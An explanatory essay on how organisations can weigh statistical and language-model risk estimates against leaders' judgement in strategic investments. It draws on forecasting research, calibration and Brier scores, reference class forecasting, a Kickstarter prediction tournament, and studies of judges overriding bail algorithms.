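# Weighing algorithmic risk estimates against leadership judgement in strategic decisions

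## What do a model and a leader disagree about when they assess an initiative?

A strategic decision commits large resources, is hard to reverse and shapes many later choices. Examples include building a factory, buying a competitor and entering a foreign market. Before making such a decision, an organisation usually wants a risk estimate, which is a stated probability that the initiative will fail, or a distribution over its possible results, by a fixed date and under a fixed definition of failure. A model is any explicit procedure that turns recorded information into such an estimate, from a table of past cases to a large language model. Leadership judgement is the assessment of the people with authority over the decision, who draw on experience and on information that may be unrecorded. Sometimes the model gives a high probability of failure while the leaders expect success. This is often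 a disagreement about the odds, but people who agree on the odds can still disagree about whether to go ahead.

### Why the risk is hard to estimate

*What Makes a Decision Strategic?* proposed that a choice is strategic to the extent that it depends on and affects the firm's other current choices, the choices of other actors, and the firm's own choices over time. Size alone is not enough. For example, a new factory is worth little without a sales force to match, a rival may build one too, and the building limits what the firm can do ten years later. Leiblein, Reuer and colleagues (2022) apply this definition to firms that work across borders in *When are global decisions strategic?* They point out that the more choices depend on one another, the harder it is to learn what any single one contributed, and that noisy or late feedback makes this harder still.

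A car insurer sees thousands of accidents a year and can correct its prices the next year. By contrast, a company may make a handful of large acquisitions in a decade, wait years to learn how each turned out, and have no way to undo the bad ones. It also never sees what would have happened if it had declined.

Experience doesn't reliably fix this. Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, studied mergers between American banks and found that the better managers thought their earlier acquisitions had gone, the worse the next one performed. The effect grew with experience, but it was weaker where managers had systematically written down what they knew and where their past deals were more varied. Zollo's explanation is partly that managers misread causes and, more fundamentally, that the results of such deals are hard to assess objectively. The second problem also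 affects models, because a model trained on a company's own list of "successful" acquisitions inherits any errors in that list.

### Where a model's number comes from

The simplest kind of model, called reference class forecasting, is a statistical summary of comparable past cases. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes the steps that Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave in 2003: identify a class of similar past initiatives, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the present project at an appropriate point on it. This is the "outside view", whereas the "inside view" is a forecast of how the project will unfold based on its own plan. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association encouraged planners in 2005 to use the method alongside traditional ones. The method's weakness is that the right class can be hard to identify.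 A hospital's new records system resembles both other software projects and other hospital projects, and the two groups may have quite different failure rates. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, note that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies.

A simulation estimates risk from the parts of the project. The analyst writes down how the result depends on a few uncertain quantities (construction cost, time to open, price, sales volume), gives each a range of values with probabilities, and has a computer draw from those ranges thousands of times. If the project fails to earn back its cost in 7,000 of 10,000 runs, the estimated chance of failure is 70%. But people choose the ranges, and often they are the same people who drew up the plan. Even when the arithmetic is correct, the estimate can therefore repeat the leaders' optimism and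 make it look precise. The estimate can also be wrong if the analyst treats problems that tend to occur together, such as delays and cost overruns, as independent.

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, are the newest kind of model. A user describes the initiative and asks for a probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) suggests this might work because such systems can combine material on thousands of topics and revise a forecast quickly when news arrives. They are hard to test on past events, because a model may have met the outcome in its training text and merely recall it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, avoids this problem by using 30 technology ventures that had launched after the models' training ended and were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter.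 The models compared the ventures in pairs, which produced a ranking by predicted funds raised. Even a very good ranking can leave open whether the top venture has a 30% or a 60% chance of success, and a leader deciding on a single large investment needs that probability.

### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A base rate is the share of comparable past initiatives that succeeded or failed. Kahneman gives an example in McKinsey Quarterly. He was writing a textbook with a team and asked one member, Seymour, how similar teams had fared. Seymour said that about 40% had failed and that finishing took seven to ten years. Kahneman concedes that this 40% base rate came from an informal survey. Seymour already had this information, but nobody on the team, including Seymour, had applied it to their own book.

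Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a model gives each of 20 projects a 30% chance of success. The estimates were well calibrated if 6 succeed, and far too low if 12 do. The outcome of a single project reveals very little about calibration, since an event with a 30% chance happens nearly one time in three, so a leader who goes ahead against the model's estimate and succeeds has not shown that the estimate was wrong.

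To score forecasts, researchers most often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. If the model estimates a 30% chance of success, the leaders estimate 60%, and the initiative succeeds, the model scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the leaders score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it fails, the model scores 0.09 and the leaders score 0.36. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% gets the best expected score by stating 60% and does worse on average by stating a higher or lower number.

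*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a low Brier score does not by itself establish how much information a forecaster extracted from each question. If only 10% of a certain type of project succeeds, someone who knows nothing else and answers 10% every time will be perfectly calibrated and score 0.09, far below the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Yet that person cannot tell a good project from a bad one. The sensible comparison is with the score from always forecasting the base rate. Recording this comparison for both models and leaders shows which tends to be more accurate.

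### What the probability leaves out

Take a company that can invest $40m in a new plant. If the plant succeeds it returns $100m, and if it fails it returns nothing. (The $100m is the return on success, not an average that already allows for failure.) With p for the probability of success, the expected value in millions of dollars is

100p − 40

which is zero at p = 0.4. This 40% is the break-even probability, the chance of success at which going ahead and not going ahead have equal expected value. The model's estimate of success is 30%, which gives an expected value of minus $10m. The leaders' 60% gives plus $20m. The disagreement matters because 40% lies between the two estimates, so one number says stop and the other says go. Their plain average, 45%, falls just above the line, so the way an organisation combines the estimates can matter as well.

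Suppose the leaders had said 35%. The expected value would be minus $5m on their estimate and minus $10m on the other, so the company should not invest on either. A wider gap may not change the decision either. Estimates of 50% and 80% are as far apart as 30% and 60%, but both favour the plant, so arguing over them before approving it would waste time, though the lower number might still affect how the company plans for trouble.

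The probability of success is only one part of assessing an initiative. The others are the consequences of success and failure, the values by which people weigh those consequences, and the options available. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) makes a similar separation in a formal model, where the payoff from an action depends on an uncertain state of the world. Prediction improves the estimate of that state. Working out the payoffs is a separate task, which the paper calls "judgment". This is narrower than leadership judgement as discussed here, since leaders also predict. In the paper's example, a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment needs to know the chance of fraud, but also the cost of refusing an honest customer and the cost of approving a thief. Similarly, a scan may show a 33.3% chance that a liver mass is malignant, but that figure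 alone is not enough to decide whether a biopsy is worthwhile.

A model usually estimates only the probability, although a simulation also gives a spread of financial results, and a large language model will list options and argue about consequences if asked. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can work out payoffs, but they don't demonstrate it. But a 30% estimate on its own includes no options, consequences or payoffs, and small changes in these change the chance of success an initiative needs. If the company could earn a sure profit of $10m by putting the same $40m elsewhere, the chance of success the plant needs would rise from 40% to 50%, even though nothing about the plant had changed.

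### Four kinds of disagreement

A leader's assessment of an initiative can differ from a model's on the facts, on what counts as failure and by when, on how much a loss would hurt, and on what the organisation can do to change the outcome. More ordinary prediction can settle only the disagreements about facts. Disagreements about what the organisation can do to change the outcome require a more demanding kind of prediction. Someone has to choose what counts as failure, and by when, and how much weight to give a loss.

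The simplest disagreements are about facts. For example, leaders may believe that a large customer will sign a contract for a plant's output, while the model's inputs include only that customer's past orders, which were small. It makes sense to gather more data, add the missing fact to the model if it checks out, and run the model again. Evidence can in principle settle this kind of disagreement, but when comparable cases are few, the company may have to decide long before the evidence is good enough to do so.

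A model and a leader may define failure differently, and the definition can greatly change the estimated risk. *The Venture Capital Secret 3 Out of 4 Start Ups Fail* (2016) reports Shikhar Ghosh's findings on more than 2,000 American companies that had received venture funding. If failure means liquidation with investors losing everything, 30% to 40% fail. If it means missing the projected return, more than 95% do. The investment firm Cambridge Associates uses a definition in between, counting every company that returned investors no more than they put in. By that measure, the failure rate of venture-backed start-ups had not risen above 60% since 2001 (Fortune, 2017). The samples differ, so the 60% is not strictly comparable with Ghosh's figures, but his range alone is wide enough to account for most disagreements between a model and a board.

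For the plant, the model's 30% might be the chance of returning $100m within five years, and the leaders' 60% the chance of ever doing so. Both could be right, and more forecasting would not reconcile them because they are estimates of different outcomes. The company has to choose which outcome to judge the plant by. If it chooses the one with no deadline, it must also recalculate the break-even probability, which will be higher because $100m in year nine is worth less than $100m in year five.

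If everyone accepts a 50% chance of success, on one definition of success, the expected value is plus $10m. But a director who counts each dollar lost as two dollars gained weighs an even chance of gaining $60m against an even chance of losing $40m, which feels like $80m. For that director the expected value is minus $10m, so they vote no, even though nobody has made a mistake about the plant. Such caution is reasonable if the loss would bankrupt the company, but harder to defend if the company runs thirty projects of this size.

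In practice, managers can be extremely cautious. Koller, Lovallo and Williams (2011), in *A bias against investment?*, asked more than 1,500 executives about a possible loss of $100m against a possible gain of $400m. The investment breaks even at a 75% risk of loss, yet most respondents would accept a risk of only 1% to 20%. A later article by Lovallo, Koller, Robert Uhlaner and Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* (2020), describes what appears to be the same survey and puts the tolerable risk at 18%. If that answer is taken literally and the $400m includes the returned stake, it means giving a dollar lost the same weight as nearly fourteen dollars gained. The question was hypothetical, and the answers may partly reflect executives' fear for their own jobs. Still, a manager this cautious would turn down the $40m plant at the leaders' 60%, even if a better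 forecast confirmed that figure.

People most easily mistake a disagreement about control for one about facts. Rosenzweig (2013), in *What Makes Strategic Decisions Different*, observes that a shopper cannot improve a jar of jam by choosing it, whereas executives can influence what happens after they choose. So the leaders may say 60% because they intend to put their best engineers on the plant and delay two other projects to free them. The model's 30% comes from plants that companies ran in the usual way. Rosenzweig also argues that seemingly excessive confidence can help bring success about. If so, leaders have a reason to be confident while carrying out the project, but it is a poor reason to write 60% in the proposal, because the estimate would also have to count the companies that were just as confident and failed.

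*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses two examples to distinguish predicting an outcome from knowing whether an action would change it. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a forecast of rain. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, and a perfect weather forecast doesn't help. Putting the best engineers on the plant is a decision of the second kind, though it is more likely to work.

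An accurate forecast can lead to a harmful decision when people mistake it for an estimate of what an intervention would achieve. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that accurately predicts shorter survival for lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. A doctor might therefore withhold radiotherapy from them as pointless. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would lose the most. They would then die sooner, as predicted, and the model would still pass its accuracy checks. Similarly, if a company withholds resources from every project with a low forecast, projects that would have benefited can fail, and their failure will make the model look accurate.

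Van Amsterdam and colleagues explain that such models estimate the chance of an outcome on the assumption that people will keep making decisions as they did before. Larger datasets and more flexible algorithms do not remove that assumption. But the leaders need to estimate the chance of success if the company acts differently, which requires either an experiment or defensible assumptions about cause and effect. For the plant, they would want to know how similar projects fared when a company moved its best engineers onto them, and whether it had picked those projects because they already looked promising.

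## How accurate are models and experienced leaders at judging risky initiatives?

Psychologists have compared human predictions with statistical ones since the 1950s, mostly in studies of patients and students. Studies of business ventures are fewer and more recent. In both areas, simple formulas or language models have often matched or beaten people who worked from the same information. But leaders deciding whether to build a new plant seldom work from exactly the same information as the model, and the studies rarely concern investments of that size.

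### Formulas against expert judgement

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting the same outcomes, such as academic success or violence. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

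William Grove and colleagues (2000) later collected 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology for *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half the studies, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas' advantage held whether or not the clinicians were experienced. The typical gain from a formula is therefore modest, but a formula seldom does much worse than a clinician and is usually cheaper.

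The formulas in these studies are mostly linear models, which multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results. Normally a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), examined cruder weights. In one example, involving 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, a formula based on their test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings that teachers later gave them (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although only 23 students could be included in that comparison. When Dawes put the three factors on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation rose to 0.48.

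Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also tried formulas with random weights. For each of five studies, they generated 10,000 formulas, fixing only whether each factor should count for or against. The table gives the average correlations between prediction and outcome.

| What people predicted | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
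| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon teachers' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Models with equal weights predicted more accurately than the judges every time, and models with random weights were at least as accurate as the judges. Most of the correlations between predictions and outcomes are still low. A university dean told Dawes that the difference between 0.2 and 0.4 didn't matter because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in the outcome, against 4% for 0.2, and that nobody had shown that anyone could predict the other 84%.

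### Why simple rules do well

A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but a person who sees the same file twice often reaches two different conclusions. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test, then fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses, using no information about which were correct. For 26 of the 29 clinicians, the formula diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician did. Kahneman and Klein see no plausible explanation except that inconsistency had made the clinicians considerably less accurate.

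The random weights suggest that the clinicians' way of weighing the factors added little. Changing the weights has little effect on the results, provided that each factor counts in the right direction. Choosing relevant factors matters more, and Dawes argues that people are good at this but bad at combining the factors afterwards. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

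The example closest to business is a 1976 study by Robert Libby, who asked 43 bank loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers worked from five financial ratios and classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. A rule based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly, and only 9 officers did better. The officers could not visit the firms or question their managers, as they could in their jobs, so the study tested only how well they combined numbers.

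A company that wants its own formula for large projects will usually have too few past cases to fit one. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases for each factor before they do better than equal weights, so a formula with five factors would need 75 to 100 completed projects. Equal weights don't have to be fitted to past cases. Leaders choose the five factors, agree whether each counts for or against a project, score every project on a common scale and add the scores. This uses the leaders' experience where it is likely to help. However, the scores only rank the projects, and the company would still need outcomes from past projects to turn a score into a probability such as 30%.

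### When experience makes intuition reliable

Some experts have excellent intuition. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and found that they relied on real signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

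Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgement and Gary Klein studied the successes of firefighters and other experts, but the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for present signs to predict later events, and the expert must have had the opportunity to learn those regularities, which requires feedback on earlier judgements. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus that intuitive expertise exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

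Strategic decisions meet the second condition poorly. A nurse may see hundreds of infants and learn within days which ones were infected, whereas large investments are rare and, as with Zollo's bank mergers, their results arrive slowly and are hard to interpret. Whether strategic decisions meet the first condition is more contested. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions*, an interview with both psychologists, Klein says that entering a market, buying a company and investing in research all fall short of a highly predictable environment but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, which they should then examine deliberately. Kahneman is more worried, pointing out that an executive can have a strong feeling about a product without considering that a rival may be ahead in developing the same one.

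Past success is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. If 100 executives each make five bets with an even chance of success, about three will win all five by luck alone. Kahneman argues that organisations tend to promote people like these three, and that hindsight then convinces the executives and their colleagues that the wins came from skill. Experience can even make forecasts worse. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Aticus Peterson and Andy Wu in which entrepreneurs with experience of carrying out projects were worse at predicting how long a product would take to reach the market.

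The two conditions may hold for one part of a decision but not another. For the $40m plant, an operations director who has opened fifteen similar plants may judge construction delays well but demand in a new country poorly. Kahneman warns that experts don't know exactly where their expertise ends. Asking which repeated experiences each part of the leaders' 60% is based on is therefore more useful than asking how experienced they are in general.

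### Forecasting from past projects

Reference class forecasting starts from what happened to similar projects instead of combining many factors. It has mostly dealt with construction costs, where records are comparatively good. *From Nobel Prize to project management*, by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, gives average cost overruns, after inflation, of about 45% for rail projects, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads.

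For a new urban rail line, the forecaster compares the final cost of each completed project in the class with its estimate at the time of approval and ranks the overruns by size. The organisation then decides what risk of an overrun it will accept. Under British guidance from 2004, planners who accepted a 50% risk on a rail project had to add 40% to their estimate. Those who accepted only a 20% risk had to add 57%, because four-fifths of past projects had stayed within that margin.

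Flyvbjerg describes how consultants applied this method to a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had a base estimate of £255m and had added a contingency of about 25%, for a total of roughly £320m. Adding 40% to the base estimate instead gave £357m, a budget with an even chance of being exceeded. Adding 57% to reduce that risk gave £400m. Both budgets were higher than the one the planners thought prudent.

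For the plant, the relevant outcome is success rather than cost. Suppose the company finds 20 comparable plants and 6 of them succeeded, which gives the model's 30%. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. The leaders' 60% lies outside this range, but the 40% that the plant needs to break even lies well inside it. The past cases are therefore decent evidence against the leaders' figure but much weaker evidence against building. A narrower class, such as plants in the same industry and country, would resemble the project more closely but contain fewer cases, which would widen the range further.

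A reference class also does little to separate good projects from bad ones. Every rail project with the same accepted risk receives the same percentage increase, however well its managers have prepared. The method is therefore poor at identifying exceptions, although it is good at correcting optimism that most projects share, and leaders usually believe their project is an exception. The forecaster can adjust for a project's particular features, but this relies on the kind of judgement that the method was meant to limit.

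### A tournament with live ventures

The most direct comparison of language models and business people is Csaszar and colleagues' prediction tournament on 30 Kickstarter ventures. The researchers collected all predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and registered them publicly before anyone knew the results. People and models read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which described the product, team and risks but left out prices and the money raised so far.

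Each of 19 language models compared 30 ventures in pairs and predicted which of the two would raise more money. Each model saw all 435 pairs in both orders, making 870 comparisons. Each model's ranking ordered the ventures by how many comparisons they won. Together, 346 managers recruited online made the same 870 comparisons, three per person. Three investors ranked all 30 ventures on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology. They were students or recent graduates of a leading business school who had previously worked in fields such as investment banking and venture capital.

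The researchers then compared each ranking with the ventures' actual order by money raised. The three investors' rank correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly scored around 0.7. With only 30 ventures, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck, so these results don't show that the managers or the weakest investor did better than guessing.

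The same results can be expressed as the share of pairs each forecaster put in the right order, which was 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the best investor, Csaszar and colleagues report 67% in their results but roughly 60% in their introduction and discussion. The higher figure fits the investor's correlation of 0.45, so the gap is about 12 percentage points rather than nearly 20. The gap is also statistically uncertain, because a test of the difference between the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.063, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

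The best of the 19 models probably also had some luck. The researchers repeated the exercise with 26 other ventures, without human competitors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.63. This second set was harder to rank because many of the ventures raised almost nothing. The ranking of the models also changed, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two rounds. Anthropic's Claude models had ranked near the bottom in the first round despite strong results on most common tests of ability. A company can't assume that a generally capable model will forecast its projects well, so it would have to test the model on its own projects.

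Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini 2.5 Pro's gave a correlation of 0.67, better than the investor alone but worse than the model alone. The investor's ranking contained some useful information, but giving it equal weight added more error than it removed. No pairing of a person with a model did better than the model alone. The only pair to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro combined it with GPT-5 Mini, another strong model, and scored 0.77, but that improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. All these pairs combined finished rankings mechanically, so the results don't show what people and models could achieve by working together.

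#### Why the managers found the biggest winners

The managers did far better on a different measure. Csaszar and colleagues added up the money raised by each forecaster's top five ventures and divided it by the money raised by the five that actually raised the most. The managers' selection scored 85%, while the best investor's scored 50%. Choosing at random would score about 19% on average.

Mistakes anywhere in the list lower the rank correlation, even putting two ventures that raised almost nothing in the wrong order. The money measure depends almost entirely on the few ventures at the top. Two of them, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised $481,926 and $428,684, which together make up 78% of the money raised by the top five. Picking both guaranteed a score of at least 78%, while missing either one kept the score below 70%. The managers must therefore have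 picked both, and the best investor must have missed at least one.

This is weak evidence that a crowd is better than an expert at finding exceptional projects, since one different choice could have reversed the result. But it shows why the measure of accuracy should match the decision. A venture fund that backs five companies out of thirty mainly needs to include the rare large success, while a company deciding on one plant needs an accurate probability, which neither measure tests.

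### Other tests of language models

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, compared language models' rankings of business models with those of human experts. One study used 60 AI-generated business models and the other used 60 competition entries. Single evaluations by the language models were often inconsistent or biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations across different models, prompts and assigned roles tended to resemble the experts'. Two leaders who each ask a chatbot once about a project's risk may therefore get rather different answers if they word the question differently.

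Asking the same model the same question repeatedly helps less than varying the models and prompts, as Doshi and colleagues did, because varying them makes the errors more likely to differ. Csaszar and colleagues ran four of the cheaper models ten times each on the second set of ventures and found no improvement on average. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.9, ten runs contain about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

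A model can agree with experts and still be inaccurate. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) also found that a language model's evaluations of business plans correlated positively with those of experienced investors. But in the Kickstarter tournament, the investors agreed only modestly with one another, and one of them did no better than chance. A model that imitates such experts could repeat their mistakes. These studies show that a model can approximate expert opinion inexpensively, but checking whether that opinion is accurate requires comparing it with later outcomes.

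General forecasting contests do score predictions against actual outcomes. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) compared the combined forecasts of 12 language models with those of 925 people on 31 questions about future events and found no significant difference in accuracy. Models did less well against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported Brier scores (lower is better) of about 0.08 for superforecasters and 0.10 for the best language model on its ForecastBench test. The institute projected that models would catch up around late 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to how they compare now. The questions also concern public events with plenty of published information, which is seldom available for one company's plant.

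### Where these results may not apply

Almost all of these comparisons gave people and models the same standardised information. This is the right design for testing which of them uses information better, but it removes the leaders' most obvious potential advantage, which is knowing things that nobody has written down. The human participants also had no authority over the ventures they judged. The managers each spent about a quarter of an hour on three comparisons, with no staff to consult and no power to change the result.

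The forecasts also covered short periods. A Kickstarter campaign closes within weeks, while it may take five years to learn whether a new plant has succeeded, and raising money is only an early step towards a successful product. Dawes considered the objection that judgement might do better over long periods. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that there is no reason to expect formulas to lose accuracy faster than people do. That is a fair reply to an objection made without evidence, but it isn't evidence about five-year forecasts.

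Companies also observe outcomes only for the initiatives they approve. Suppose a company has built plants only where a large customer had already signed a contract. Its records cannot show how much a contract matters, because every plant in them had one. A model trained on these records might give contracts no weight and greatly overestimate the chance of success for a plant without one. Leaders learn from the same incomplete history. The Kickstarter tournament avoided part of this problem because it included weak ventures that raised as little as $10, but someone had still chosen to launch each of them.

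A model fitted to plants built when interest rates were low may be too optimistic once rates rise. An experienced leader may notice the change sooner, or may keep applying lessons from the low-rate years. It is unclear which is more common, and comparisons made over a few weeks cannot answer the question.

### The argument that strategy depends on theories

Some strategy researchers doubt that anyone can judge a truly new initiative by predicting from past data. Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger wrote in 2018 that "Innovative strategies depend more on novel, well-reasoned theories than on well-crunched numbers." On this view, a good strategist has a causal theory that other people lack and uses it to identify which data matter. Felin and Matthias Holweg extended the argument to language models in 2024, reasoning that models trained on existing text should tend to reproduce accepted ideas and undervalue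 ideas that contradict them.

Felin and Holweg use the example of powered flight. Around 1900, many recorded attempts had failed, and prominent scientists doubted that people would fly any time soon. A forecast based on that record would have been pessimistic. The Wright brothers had a theory of what a flying machine needed, including a way to steer it, and they used this theory to decide which experiments to run.

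Csaszar and colleagues reply that the ventures in their study were new to the models too, and the best models still did well at ranking them. They concede that this doesn't refute the objection. Kickstarter projects come with standardised descriptions and quick results, and predicting the success of an unfamiliar business model in a new industry may be a different task. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim tested whether a model could both write and evaluate strategies. Investors were at least as interested in business plans from the language model GPT-3.5 as in plans from entrepreneurs accepted by a leading European start-up programme. Their interest doesn't establish that the plans were original or would have worked.

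The objection is more convincing about where new strategies come from than about how likely they are to succeed. Many people with new theories are wrong, and they belong in the reference class alongside those who were right. Samuel Langley also had a theory of flight, and his government-funded aircraft crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. Someone deciding in 1903 which of them to fund could not have chosen based on who had a theory. But the Wrights had tested theirs with gliders and a wind tunnel, and an outsider could have examined the results. Leaders whose 60% rests on a new theory of the market can similarly write down what the theory predicts, especially where it differs from the model, and check some of those predictions before spending the $40m.

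## When does a leader know something the model does not?

Meehl's 1954 book also described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to estimate a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, so its estimate stays at 90% even though he is now much less likely to go. Psychologists now call any rare, decisive fact outside a model's inputs a "broken leg".

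Leaders who expect success despite a pessimistic estimate are often claiming to know something the model does not. If they act on that claim, they override the model. An override is a decision by a person with authority that departs from what the model's estimate implies. Building the $40m plant would be an override, because the model gives it a 30% chance of success and it needs a 40% chance to break even. Some overrides improve results, but in several of the settings where researchers have measured them, they made results worse on average.

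### Why people find too many broken legs

Dawes, Meehl and David Faust argued in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it, so they make more mistaken corrections than correct ones. One reason is that few facts are as decisive as a broken leg, which a doctor can check and which almost rules out a trip to the cinema. A board might cite a regional manager's enthusiasm, which might help a little, but plenty of failed projects had enthusiastic managers too. Almost every large initiative is also unusual in some way, so leaders who want to disagree with a model will find a reason.

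Meehl's example also differs from the usual boardroom case because the broken leg lowers a high probability to nearly zero. A single fact can easily do that, since a project that lacks one essential part will fail. Leaders defending the plant want to raise a low probability, and one fact is seldom enough for that. A signed contract for the plant's whole output would settle the question of demand, but the plant would still have to open on time and run properly.

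Bail courts provide unusually detailed evidence on when people overrule an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of misconduct, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges often overruled it. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if each judge had followed the algorithm while releasing the same share of defendants. The comparison holds that share fixed because a judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may be more lenient but no worse at predicting misconduct.

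On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) caution that the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group contains about six people.

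The successful judges had about as much experience as the others, and they overruled the algorithm about as often and for defendants who looked similar in the records. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, a vivid event with almost no bearing on the next defendant. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money problems, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

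Angelova and colleagues also built a model that imitated the judges' decisions using only the recorded information, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had. The stronger judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they were using relevant facts missing from the records. Neither experience nor a willingness to overrule the algorithm distinguished the stronger judges, and the researchers needed a large number of cases to identify them.

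### Private information, known faults and control

Leaders can justify overriding the model on three main grounds, which call for different evidence. The first is private information, meaning relevant facts that the leaders have and the model's inputs lack, such as a supplier's confidential plan to close a factory. The second is a known fault in the model or its data. The third is control, meaning that the leaders can change how the initiative turns out. Leaders often mix these together in a general claim that the model "doesn't understand our business".

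Private information is the easiest ground to check, because someone can usually confirm the fact. It is harder to establish how much the fact matters. If past records include the same kind of fact, the analyst can add it to the model. Often they don't, because nobody recorded which earlier plants had, say, a friendly local government. The leaders then have to judge its importance themselves, and the weaker judges went wrong at this step.

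Known faults can be mundane, such as a cost entered in the wrong currency, or a set of 20 comparable plants in which 8 used a technology that nobody builds any more. People working with a model sometimes notice such errors. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. A glitch made the tool show wrong scores for some cases, and the staff were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases.

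Finding a fault shows that an estimate is unreliable, but not whether it is too low. If 8 of the 20 plants are irrelevant and 3 of those 8 succeeded, then only 3 of the remaining 12 succeeded, and the base rate falls from 30% to 25%. The sensible response is to fix the fault and rerun the model. Leaders can also ask whether they would have checked the list of plants so carefully if the model had estimated an 80% chance of success.

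Control is the hardest ground to assess. The economist Eric Van den Steen argues in theoretical work that a leader's commitment can affect how well a strategy works. Employees and partners have to make their own investments in a strategy, such as learning a new technology, and they benefit only if the company stays with it. They are more willing to invest if the leader clearly believes in the strategy and has the authority to see it through. On this argument, the same plan can be more likely to succeed under a committed chief executive than under a doubtful one, and a model that does not include who is in charge would not reflect the difference.

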